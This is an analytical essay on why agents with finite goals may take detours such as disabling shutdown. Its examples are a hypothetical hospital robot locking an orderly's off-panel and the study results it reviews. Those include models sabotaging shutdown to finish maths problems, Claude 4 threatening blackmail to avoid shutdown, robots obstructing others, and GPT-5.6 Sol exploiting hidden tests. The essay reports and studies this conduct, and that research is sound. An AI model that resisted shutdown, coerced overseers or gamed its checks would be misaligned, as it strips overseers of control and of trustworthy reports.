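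A robot with a non-conflicting strategy can still block another robot. Majumdar and colleagues describe a case in which the other robot must return to the lower left to recharge before it can go to the upper right. The controlled robot waits in the middle passage for the other to reach the upper right, and so blocks its way to the charger. The strategy formally leaves the other robot a route to the upper right, but that robot doesn't have enough charge to take it.

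The condition protects only what someone has written down as an assumption. If a cleaner also uses the passage and no assumption mentions her, a non-conflicting robot may still park in front of her. The delivery formula $\neg h\,\mathsf{U}\,g$ contains no assumptions, so every strategy for it is non-conflicting, including the one that locks the orderly's panel.

### Later work on assumptions

Some researchers have looked for assumptions that no strategy of the controller can falsify, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls *ensurable*. The maze with the jumping robot is an example. Bloem and colleagues had already discussed a condition of this kind and called it rather strong. In a real building, it would rule out most assumptions about doors, since a robot can usually stand in a doorway.

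Other researchers accept assumptions that a controller could break, and look for controllers that don't break them. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) computes controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting any of its assumptions. In a more general version, called an obliging game, the controller must achieve its own objective while always leaving a way for it and the environment to achieve a second objective together. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) gives algorithms that in many cases improve on earlier ones by an exponential factor.

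Assumptions can also fail without the controller causing the failure, and the implication then permits the controller to stop working. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification is satisfied whatever the system does next, so it may stop serving planes altogether.

Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, try to prevent both kinds of failure. Their example is a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. For each set of doors, their software computes in advance a strategy that visits as many rooms as possible without blocking any door. While the robot runs, monitors estimate which doors keep opening, and the robot increasingly uses the strategy for those doors. Krishna and colleagues prove that the robot eventually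 settles on the right strategy if the environment isn't adversarial. This condition requires, among other things, that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening. In their benchmarks, settling on the right strategy took a few hundred steps.

### Does a deadline prevent it?

The maze robot parks forever because its specification covers infinite runs, and no finite period of blocking can falsify "the other robot visits this corner infinitely often". A deadline would let it leave eventually, but the robot would still have a reason to block.

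Bloem and colleagues give an everyday example with a fixed end. A coach promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, and can keep this promise by injuring one of them in the last few minutes. Computed controllers can also win in finite time in the games that Ehlers and colleagues study, where a player with no legal move loses immediately. If the rules require another robot to move at every step and forbid it from entering an occupied cell, a controller can win by boxing it in.

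The hospital robot can face the same choice. Suppose its formula over T steps is

$$\mathsf{F}o \rightarrow \mathsf{F}g$$

or "if the door is ever open, the robot reaches the ward". The door opens at the first step unless the robot stands against it. Once the door is open, the robot has the same three-step route as before, with a 2 per cent risk on each step.

The robot satisfies the formula with probability 0.9412 if it lets the door open and goes straight to the ward, and with probability 1 if it stands against the door until step T. The second probability stays at 1 even if an orderly switches the robot off, as long as nobody moves it out of the way. In the maze, blocking was only as good as the intended strategy, because that strategy always worked. Here the delivery can fail, so blocking is strictly better, and a robot that maximizes its satisfaction probability will never deliver the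 medicine.

If the engineer deletes the condition, leaving only $\mathsf{F}g$, a robot that stands against the door succeeds with probability 0. The robot then has a reason to let the door open and, if there is time, to lock the orderly's panel on the way.

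## What do agents trained by reinforcement learning on such specifications do?

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error instead of computing it from a model. Agents trained on temporal-logic formulas usually reach the required places and avoid the forbidden ones. No researcher appears to have reported such an agent acquiring a resource or removing a threat that wasn't in its formula. But training usually rewards something other than the probability of satisfying the formula, and the training environments contain almost nothing to acquire or remove.

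### From a formula to a trained policy

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, describe a typical training pipeline:

1. Software translates the formula into an automaton. Because LTL describes infinite traces, they use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. If a task can be finished, the accepting state leads only back to itself, so reaching it once is enough.
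2. The automaton runs alongside the environment. The software never builds the whole product process, and only updates the automaton's state as each label arrives.
3. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when the automaton is in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.
4. Later rewards count for less. A reward after *t* steps is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where γ is a discount rate below 1.
5. A learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts a neural network so that actions followed by more discounted reward than expected become more likely.

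DeepLTL modifies this pipeline so that one agent can follow formulas it never trained on. During training, the agent is given random sequences of targets, each with things to avoid on the way. It gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for entering something it should avoid, and either result ends the episode. The sequences start with a single target and grow longer as the agent improves. When a user supplies a formula, the software lists the paths through the automaton that would satisfy it. The trained network estimates the value of each path, and the agent follows the one with the highest estimate.

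Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three environments. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with letters on 24 of its cells. ZoneEnv is a walled floor with eight coloured circles, where a robot steers using distance sensors. FlatWorld is a plane with overlapping coloured regions.

### Discounting can reverse the ranking

For a task with one final reward, a policy that succeeds with probability *p* after exactly *k* steps scores $p\gamma^k$. In the orderly example, the direct route succeeds with probability 0.9412 in three steps, and locking the panel first succeeds with probability 0.9575 in five. With a discount rate of 0.99, the scores are

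$$\text{Direct: } 0.9412 \times 0.99^3 \approx 0.913 \qquad\qquad \text{Lock the panel first: } 0.9575 \times 0.99^5 \approx 0.911$$

The direct route now scores higher. The two routes tie when $\gamma^2 = 0.9412/0.9575$, which gives the earlier break-even rate of about 0.991.

Jackermeier and Abate used a different discount rate in each environment. The table applies their rates to the orderly example. The last two columns give the longest detour that would be worth taking if there were enough time before the deadline.

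| Discount rate | Used in | Direct route | Lock the panel first | Longest detour, 3-step route | Longest detour, 10-step route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | – | 0.941 | 0.958 | 2 steps | 9 steps |
| 0.998 | ZoneEnv | 0.936 | 0.948 | 2 steps | 8 steps |
| 0.99 | – | 0.913 | 0.911 | 1 step | 6 steps |
| 0.98 | FlatWorld | 0.886 | 0.866 | 1 step | 4 steps |
| 0.94 | LetterWorld | 0.782 | 0.703 | none | 2 steps |

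Discounting therefore shortens the detours worth taking but doesn't rule them out. Even at 0.94, a two-step detour is worthwhile before a ten-step route.

A penalty for failure has the opposite effect. Suppose the training software gave the robot −1 whenever the orderly or a breakdown stopped it, as DeepLTL does when an agent enters something it should avoid. The break-even rate would fall to about 0.983, so a robot trained at 0.99 would again do better by locking the panel.

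Jackermeier and Abate deliberately discount every step because, they write, people in practice often want policies that take fewer steps, "even if their overall satisfaction probability might be slightly reduced". The reduction can also be large. Suppose a safe route to a target takes 400 steps and always works, while a gamble takes one step and works half the time. With a discount factor of 0.998, the safe route scores 0.45 and the gamble scores 0.499, so the optimal policy takes the gamble.

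In tasks that never end, rewards can favour the riskier policy even without time pressure. Jackermeier and Abate give an example in which one action always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. The other action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, and otherwise leads to a loop that is in an accepting state at every step. With a discount factor of 0.998, the safe action scores about 250 and the risky one 495, because the risky loop gives rewards twice as often. The risky action scores higher at any discount factor above about 0.01, so moving the factor closer to 1 doesn't make the safe action score higher.

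One remedy is *eventual discounting*, which discounts each successive visit to an accepting state but not the steps between visits. The best policy under this scheme falls short of the maximum satisfaction probability by at most

$$2\log(1/\gamma)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi$$

where $O_\pi$ is the expected number of accepting visits that policy π makes on runs that fail. A failed delivery never reaches an accepting state, so for the hospital robot this bound is zero. A robot that maximized this score exactly would lock the panel. Jackermeier and Abate say DeepLTL could use eventual discounting, but leave the experiments to future work.

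Another option is to drop the discount, as Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) do in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*. They reward whole runs of a fixed length. If the reward is 1 when a run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, their objective is exactly the satisfaction probability.

The discount rate can therefore affect whether a trained robot has a reason to lock the panel, even though engineers chose the rate for speed and did not consider the orderlies or the panel.

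### What a learner can guarantee

An engineer who knows the building can choose a discount rate high enough to rank the policies correctly. In the orderly example, any rate above 0.9914 works. But no single rate works for every building because, whatever the rate, some building will have a safer route so long that discounting outweighs the added safety.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof of a stronger result, that there is no general way to translate the goal of reaching a target into discounted rewards so that a policy optimal for the rewards is also optimal, or even nearly optimal, for the original goal.

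Learning has another limit when the task has no deadline. A robot that has tried a door 1,000 times without success can't tell whether the door never opens or opens once in a million tries. If the robot can keep trying forever, it is certain to fail in the first case and certain to succeed in the second. This is why learning guarantees that don't depend on the environment's probabilities exist only for finitary specifications, such as those with a fixed horizon. With a fixed horizon, the robot's chance of success is nearly the same whether the door never opens or almost never does.

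Palasamudram and colleagues avoid both limits by not using rewards and by guaranteeing optimality only asymptotically. At stage *k*, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has probability at least $1/2^k$. It simulates the environment enough times that, if this assumption is correct, it finds a policy within $1/2^k$ of the best with at most a $1/2^k$ chance of error. Eventually the assumption is correct and the permitted shortfall is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy the algorithm produces after some finite stage is optimal.

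In the orderly example, the smallest transition probability is the 0.001 risk of a breakdown, so the guess is correct from stage 10, when it is $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.00098. If the direct route is the closest competitor, the gap is 0.0163, far more than the permitted shortfall. The chance of an error at stage 10 or any later stage is at most 1 in 512. So with probability at least 99.8 per cent, every policy from stage 10 onwards locks the panel. A learner that maximizes reward discounted at 0.99 would instead settle on the direct route, however long it trained.

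The algorithm can't detect when it has reached this point, because that depends on probabilities it isn't given. An engineer may therefore stop training before the robot has learned the detour.

### The learning signal is weak

Even with the right objective, a learner that relies on trial and error needs a lot of experience to discover that locking the panel helps. A standard statistical test at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, needs about 2,800 episodes of each policy to tell success rates of 0.9412 and 0.9575 apart. (The earlier figure of about 1,400 was for a difference of twice its standard error, which the same test would detect only about half the time.)

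A learning algorithm faces the same noise, even though it doesn't run such a test. It also has to try the detour. Suppose an untrained robot picks randomly among five actions at each step, and each route requires one particular action at every step. It completes the three-step direct route in one episode in 125, and the five-step route in one in 3,125. It will probably become good at the direct route long before it has much evidence about the panel. A language-model agent may not face this obstacle, because its earlier training may have covered what locks and switches do.

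Hau and Abate (2026) point out in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* that methods that learn only from feedback can struggle when reward comes only after the whole formula is satisfied. Their agent instead estimates the transition probabilities and plans with those estimates. For the hospital robot, this would make the panel's effect much easier to find. A few hundred steps with the panel unlocked and a few hundred with it locked are enough to tell a 2 per cent risk per step from a 0.1 per cent risk. The robot could then calculate that locking the panel is worthwhile, without comparing thousands of deliveries.

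Some software adds intermediate steps to a specification to help the agent learn. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, which looks for parts of a task where the agent's success rate is below a chosen threshold. In one example, the agent must pass through a middle region that includes a trap it can't escape. AutoSpec removes the trap from the region the agent is told to reach. It can also add a waypoint or an alternative path.

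Any run that satisfies AutoSpec's refined formula also satisfies the original. This still allows detours, since an agent can visit the panel first and then make the delivery. AutoSpec adds waypoints that the user didn't ask for when they raise the success rate. These are the closest thing in this research to a learned detour, but their purpose is to make the route easier to learn, and AutoSpec doesn't change any part of the task that already meets the threshold.

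### How well recent systems satisfy their formulas

In Jackermeier and Abate's tests on 16 finite tasks, DeepLTL succeeded in between 86 and 100 per cent of episodes. Two earlier systems, LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, did worse on most of the tasks. DeepLTL succeeded 98 per cent of the time on a formula that produced an automaton with 656 states, but only 82 per cent of the time on a much simpler formula that required it to avoid five letters at once.

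In another test, the robot could head for either a green or a yellow zone, but going to green risked crossing a forbidden blue zone. GCRL-LTL chose green without considering the blue zone and succeeded in only 9.2 per cent of episodes, while DeepLTL chose yellow and succeeded in 79.6 per cent. So a trained agent can choose a safer route because it makes success more likely.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduced GenZ-LTL, which trains an agent to reach one target at a time and treats the things to avoid as a strict constraint. On one ZoneEnv task, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 99 per cent of episodes and DeepLTL in 89 per cent, but GenZ-LTL's successful episodes took longer, averaging 380 steps compared with 328. At the discount factor of 0.998 that DeepLTL uses there, these averages give both systems a discounted score of about 0.46. Two agents can therefore have nearly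 the same discounted score even when their success rates differ by ten percentage points.

In SpecRLBench, Guo and colleagues tested five systems on the same formulas. The fifth was RAD-embeddings, which learns a numerical summary of each automaton. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each system satisfied a formula unlike those in its training, followed by the percentage in which it entered something forbidden.

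| System | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 1 / 23 | 4 / 40 | 0 / 53 |
| GCRL-LTL | 66 / 10 | 63 / 11 | 82 / 17 |
| RAD-embeddings | 79 / 11 | 69 / 15 | 75 / 2 |
| DeepLTL | 70 / 3 | 71 / 13 | 95 / 2 |
| GenZ-LTL | 94 / 0 | 96 / 1 | 100 / 0 |

The systems generally did better on formulas like those in their training. For example, DeepLTL succeeded in 83 per cent of LetterWorld episodes with familiar formulas, compared with 70 per cent with less familiar ones.

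The two percentages don't add up to 100 because DeepLTL ran out of time in 27 per cent of these LetterWorld episodes. It failed for other reasons in only 3 per cent. An agent that fails because it is slow needs a better route, and a detour would usually delay it further.

On endless tasks, agents broke their safety conditions more often. When the task was to keep visiting several letters while avoiding others, agents trained with DeepLTL entered a forbidden cell in 37 per cent of episodes, and those trained with GenZ-LTL did so in 3 per cent.

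GenZ-LTL's main limitation is that it plans only one target ahead. If a target takes too long to reach, the agent switches to another that the automaton allows. If none is left, it reports failure, even though a different choice earlier might have satisfied the formula. Planning one target ahead also makes detours less likely, because an agent trained only to reach its current target has no reason to prepare for later ones.

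Two other systems change the objective in ways that affect detours. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi train one network to predict discounted reward and another to predict whether the agent will break a safety condition. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to be safe. They report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots and tested the system on a real robot arm reaching for goals in a cluttered, cabinet-like space. The safety network covers only conditions written in the formula, so if the hospital's formula doesn't mention the panel, locking it counts as safe.

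*Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) breaks a complex formula into a network of simpler problems, each with its own value function. It tests this method on a team of drones and a four-legged robot in two tasks called Herding and Delivery. The agents maximize a *robustness score*, which measures the margin by which a run satisfies the formula, rather than a probability, because the underlying theory assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. For example, a robot that passes half a metre from a forbidden area may score 0.5, while one that passes a metre away scores 1.

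A robustness score can create an incentive for detours even when success is certain. Suppose a trolley forces the delivery robot to pass half a metre from the isolation room. A robot that maximizes satisfaction probability has no reason to move the trolley if it is sure to get past safely. A robot that maximizes robustness may gain by moving it, because the extra clearance raises its score. Temporal-logic goals are thought to be bounded partly because a successful run can't score any higher, and that reason doesn't apply to robustness scores.

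### Is there anything to acquire, remove or obstruct?

An agent can take a detour only if its environment offers one. The navigation and arm environments above offer very little:

| Environment | What the agent can do | Anything to acquire? | Any threat to remove? | Anyone to obstruct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | move one cell | no | no | no |
| FlatWorld | move in eight directions | no | no | no |
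| ZoneEnv | drive or walk | no | no, it can only avoid walls and zones | no |
| ZoneEnv with moving zones | drive or walk | no | no, it can only keep clear | no |
| ZoneEnv with several robots | drive or walk | no | no | other robots, but collisions are ignored |
| SpecRLBench robot arm | move the arm and gripper | no | no | no |

In the version with several robots, Guo and colleagues used policies trained on one robot at a time, so the robots could not have learned to obstruct each other. The robots also share a single formula, and blocking a teammate would usually make that formula harder to satisfy. The arm can't pick anything up, because the benchmark omits grasping and placing to keep the focus on temporal logic.

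In LetterWorld, a detour also cannot improve an ideal agent's chance of success. Once the letters are in place, nothing happens by chance and the agent sees the whole grid, so an ideal agent would satisfy every achievable formula with probability 1. Real agents still fail, but from lack of skill rather than any threat in the grid.

An agent trained with GenZ-LTL would have trouble noticing a useful object even if someone added one. To make learning easier, the software can reduce what the agent senses about coloured zones to two sets of readings, one for the current target and one for everything it must avoid. If the panel were a zone that the formula doesn't mention, it would appear in neither set. The agent could still reach it by chance, but it couldn't sense it from a distance and head for it.

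Manganaris and colleagues explain why robots need temporal logic with the example of a warehouse robot that must restock shelves while staying close enough to its charger for its current battery level. The engineer writes the need for a resource, power, into the task as a safety condition, so a robot that returns to its charger under this specification would be following instructions rather than discovering that power is useful.

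In Herding, steering others may be the task itself rather than a detour. The clutter in the arm's cabinet is more like a removable obstacle. But the arm's task is to reach its goals safely around the clutter, and Manganaris and colleagues don't describe it clearing a path first.

### Agents that did lock things away

Reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour when the environment allows it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019), two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. An agent could lock an object in place, and only its own team could then unlock it.

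In a game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to push ramps against the walls and climb over. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders then locked every box and ramp before taking shelter. The reward function had no term for any of these objects. The agents learned with PPO, which DeepLTL also uses.

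Their reward differed from a temporal-logic formula. At each step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. A hider team that was seen once could still earn more by hiding again. Under the formula "always hidden", being seen once would make the whole game a failure, whatever the hiders did afterwards. Rewards at every step also gave the agents far more feedback than a single result at the end would have.

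Detours also had unusually few drawbacks in the game. The seekers couldn't move during an opening phase in which nobody earned any reward, so the hiders could lock things away without being caught. The hospital robot, by contrast, has to lock the panel while the orderly can still switch the robot off.

The OpenAI agents also trained for much longer. In a standard run, they needed about 130 million games of 240 steps, or roughly 32 billion steps, to learn to lock away the ramps, while Jackermeier and Abate trained their agents for 15 million steps, about 2,000 times fewer. The hiders faced opponents who kept finding new ways to beat them, so defences were worth far more to them than the 1.6 percentage points the panel is worth to the robot.

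Agents in the hide-and-seek experiment learned to remove threats without a survival instinct or a direct reward for doing so, but this doesn't show that agents would learn the same behavior from a pass-or-fail formula when they have no opponent and gain little from removing threats.

### What the absence of detours shows

The lack of reported detours is very weak evidence that agents trained on formulas wouldn't take them, because the agents in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv couldn't have acquired resources or disabled threats under any objective. Success rates might not reveal a small gain either, so researchers would have to watch what the agents did. With 500 episodes for each of two policies, a typical number in the GenZ-LTL tests, a standard test would detect a gain of 1.6 points only about one time in five.

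The results show that agents can learn to follow complicated instructions without learning anything about gathering resources, provided that resources don't help. An engineer who trains a robot in a simulator without panels, keys or orderlies has little reason to fear that it will already be inclined to lock things when it reaches the hospital. This is less reassuring if the robot keeps learning there.

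A small change to ZoneEnv would provide a proper test. Suppose a task takes 250 steps and the robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of being shut down at each step. Add a visible zone that ends this risk for good but isn't mentioned in the formula, and suppose that visiting it first adds 50 steps. Going straight to the target succeeds with probability 0.779, and visiting the zone first succeeds with probability 0.951. The break-even discount rate is about 0.996, so a well-trained robot should visit the zone if the discount rate is 0.998 and skip it if the rate is 0.99. About 60 episodes of each policy would be enough to detect the difference in success. If robots trained at 0.998 reliably ignored the zone even after trying it many times, that would be evidence that trained agents are less prone to detours than the calculation predicts.

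## What do language-model agents do on finite pass-or-fail tasks?

Language-model agents have blocked shutdowns that would have interrupted a finite task, which is the kind of detour the argument predicts. Most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions were clear, and the models that researchers tested after the task was finished always allowed the shutdown. Agents have also passed tasks by exploiting the grading program, which is a different problem.

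A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent reasons, calls a tool and reads the result until it completes the task or reaches a limit on turns, time or money. AI companies train many of these agents by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic checker marks as passed or failed. If *c* stands for "the checker passes the work", this training rewards something close to $\mathsf{F}c$ over T steps. Unlike agents trained on explicit formulas in grids and coloured zones, these agents work on computers, where they could switch off programs and use other machines.

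Finite pass-or-fail tasks only loosely resemble temporal-logic tasks. Nobody writes a formula, so the agent has to work out from English instructions which demand matters most. The checker is a proxy for the goal and may pass bad work or fail good work. Companies also train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so it may not choose the actions most likely to pass.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* points out that an agent may repeat its cycle of reasoning and calling tools forever if no effective limit covers that cycle. An agent that keeps running after it should have finished may therefore have a software bug rather than an interest in doing more.

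### A shutdown in the middle of the task

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown to finish a set of maths problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a later paper on these experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which covers thirteen models. Each model had to run a command to get its next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

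OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad calls them the three most capable models in the study.

The set-up resembles the hospital robot and the orderly's panel. The list of problems is finite, and the task doesn't ask the model to do anything about shutdowns, but preventing one lets it finish. The main difference is the size of the gain. Locking the panel raises the robot's chance of success by 1.6 percentage points, while preventing the shutdown raises the model's chance of finishing from 0 to almost 1, because a model that is shut down can't answer the remaining problems. The experiment therefore shows that some models will remove a threat that is sure to happen and has just been announced to them, but not that they would look for small risks and remove those too.

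Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He is more interested in the results when the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers explained that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

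### Were the instructions unclear?

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment, mainly on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to keep requesting maths problems until it received the message "Done", then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down, so a model that kept requesting problems as instructed would be unable to submit its answers.

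The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately. With no instructions about shutdown, the model complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. Much of its behaviour in the other 93 per cent was harmless, such as trying to submit its answers early or save its results. Submitting early is a sensible response to a shorter deadline and doesn't interfere with the shutdown. The 93 per cent therefore isn't comparable with Palisade's rates, which count only models that went on to answer more problems.

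| What the model was told about shutdown | Palisade: runs with resistance | Google DeepMind: runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 88–95% (o3, GPT-5, Grok 4) | 93% |
| Allow it | 0% (GPT-5), 2% (o3), 72% (Grok 4) | 16% |
| Allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% (Grok 4) | – |
| It takes priority over all other instructions | 2% (Grok 4) | 0% |

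In the 16 per cent of runs where Gemini was told to comply but didn't, its written reasoning always mentioned needing to complete its main task, or at least to keep its progress. When the instructions made the priority clear and explained how to comply, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied in another 1,000 runs in which the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate of non-compliance is probably below 0.3 per cent. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

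Google DeepMind concludes that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive does. This is a good argument against a strong survival drive, which should have been visible when the model was about to be wiped. But it does little to challenge the argument about detours. Ambiguity explains why the model treated finishing the problems as its main goal, and the argument about detours predicts that a model with that goal will prevent the shutdown.

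Clarifying the instructions also changes the goal, just as the hospital changes its robot's goal by forbidding it to lock the panel. A model that prevents a shutdown after being told that shutdown takes priority has not done what it was asked to do. We would therefore expect full compliance both from models that never remove threats and from models that remove them unless told not to.

In the comments on the post, one participant distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model reasons that it should prevent its shutdown because being shut down would stop it from doing its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model inclined to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. Another participant replied that the narrow kind was what had always worried him, since a model could work out the same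 subgoal again for each new task. The narrow kind is the relevant one for finite specifications, because the hospital robot has only its current delivery to protect.

They also disagreed about how much instructions can achieve. The first participant argued that avoiding the worst long-term subgoals becomes fairly tractable if a model reliably obeys side constraints in plain English. The second expected each instruction to prevent only the behaviour it names, and guessed that a general request to respect the user's intent wouldn't have stopped the models from avoiding shutdown. Neither cited a test of that guess. The hospital runs into the problem the second participant described when it forbids the robot to lock the panel and the robot shuts the orderly in a side room instead.

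### Did the models think it was a puzzle?

Gemini's reasoning often mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. Google DeepMind, using a model to classify the reasoning, found this in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs without advance instructions and in 89 per cent of those where Gemini had been told in advance to comply. With that instruction, Gemini failed to comply without mentioning this possibility in only about 2 per cent of all runs.

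One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, a player may reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game. A model that thinks this way prevents the shutdown because it believes the examiner wants it to, so its behavior would be weak evidence of what it would do on a real job. But a model may suspect a test without acting on that suspicion, and one that does act on it could also have another reason to prevent the shutdown.

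Grok 4's behaviour is the hardest to blame on unclear instructions, because it still resisted in about 70 per cent of runs under two fairly plain ones. Google DeepMind's researchers didn't test Grok 4, but in their own environment they found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than the ones they wrote themselves, so better wording might have worked on Grok 4 too. Thorstad instead concludes that most of the problem lies with one model out of thirteen. He also cautions against drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task in which no model could have done significant harm.

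Another experiment he describes is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post noted that Anthropic's experiments seemed to show models resisting shutdown even without a specific goal. If so, some models may resist for reasons unrelated to completing a task, and a bounded task wouldn't remove those reasons.

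### Agents that finish and stop

LeCun's point that a robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has brought the coffee can be tested on language models. Google DeepMind returned to its original instructions, without the later clarification, and moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with the shutdown in all 1,000 of its runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs.

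Moving the shutdown from before submission to after it raised Gemini's compliance from 7 to 100 per cent. A drive to survive would apply equally at both times, but a model that prevents shutdown only to finish its task should stop doing so once it has submitted, as Gemini did.

The formula in that case is already settled, so an agent that cared only about the task would be indifferent between complying and resisting. These models never resisted, presumably because they also tend to do what users ask, and that tendency decides between options that are equally good for the task. The hospital robot has no such tendency unless an engineer adds one. The maths problems were also very easy, so the models had little doubt that they had finished, and such doubt can give an agent a reason to keep checking.

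### Pushing a bounded quantity ever higher

Some language models consume without limit even when this lowers their score. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to keep a quantity near a target. At each step, the model chose how much to consume from an unlimited supply, and a random change moved the quantity up or down. The reward fell if the quantity strayed too far from the target. Each model had ten trials of 100 steps on each version of the task.

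Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but when they had two independent quantities, they often pushed one far above its target, usually after an initial period of success. In one trial, GPT-4o mini controlled both quantities well for about 40 steps and then let one climb, ending 227 above its target of 100. In another, it began consuming 5 more units at almost every step and ended nearly 11,000 above the target. In some trials, the models succeeded to the end. Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their raw data but don't report how many trials failed, because they wanted to illustrate the kinds of failure rather than rank the models.

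These models weren't gathering resources as a means to anything, since the supply was unlimited and going over the target was itself a failure. According to the argument about detours, an agent will acquire more when this makes success more likely, but here it made success less likely. The results do count against a different assumption, that giving a model a bounded goal will make it behave modestly.

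Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximizing when uncertain, have trouble keeping track of two objectives, or copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The published action sequences best fit the last explanation. In a related task, GPT-4o mini had to divide up to ten units per step between two objectives, each with diminishing returns. It chose 5 and 5, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and so on down to 0 and 10, which it repeated until step 100. Near the end of one runaway trial, its consumption went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. Continuing a number pattern would explain this countdown better than maximizing would.

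A hint to balance the two objectives improved performance on that related task but didn't eliminate the failures. Both models date from 2024, and larger, newer ones may behave differently.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Suppose a scanner in the ward's hatch records a delivery whenever something heavy lands on it. A robot scored by the scanner can pass by dropping a brick into the hatch. That makes "the scanner records a delivery" true, but "the medicine is at the ward" remains false.

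An action is a detour, rather than an exploit of the checker, if it would still help when the checker never made a mistake. Extra key cards would still help the robot get into the ward, and locking the panel would still protect it on the way, but the brick would be useless. Exploiting a checker is a sign that someone has specified or measured the wrong thing, and it can happen even if resources and threats play no part in the task.

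A low chance of honest success makes both more attractive. If the robot delivers the medicine with probability 0.6 and the brick fools the scanner with probability 0.9, a robot whose only goal is a passing record will use the brick. If an inspector catches the trick with probability *q* and marks it as a failure, the brick is the better choice only when 0.9(1 − *q*) > 0.6, or *q* < 1/3.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that this kind of behaviour made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost impossible to measure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The test estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes 50% of the time. It measures capability, unlike the horizon T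 of a specification.

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In some runs the model got information about hidden tests, and in one task it found code describing the expected answer. Excluding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the longer tasks, so the model must have cheated in every run METR had for them. This would be expected if agents exploit checkers more when honest success is less likely, but METR doesn't draw this conclusion and says the wording of the instructions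 can also affect how often models cheat.

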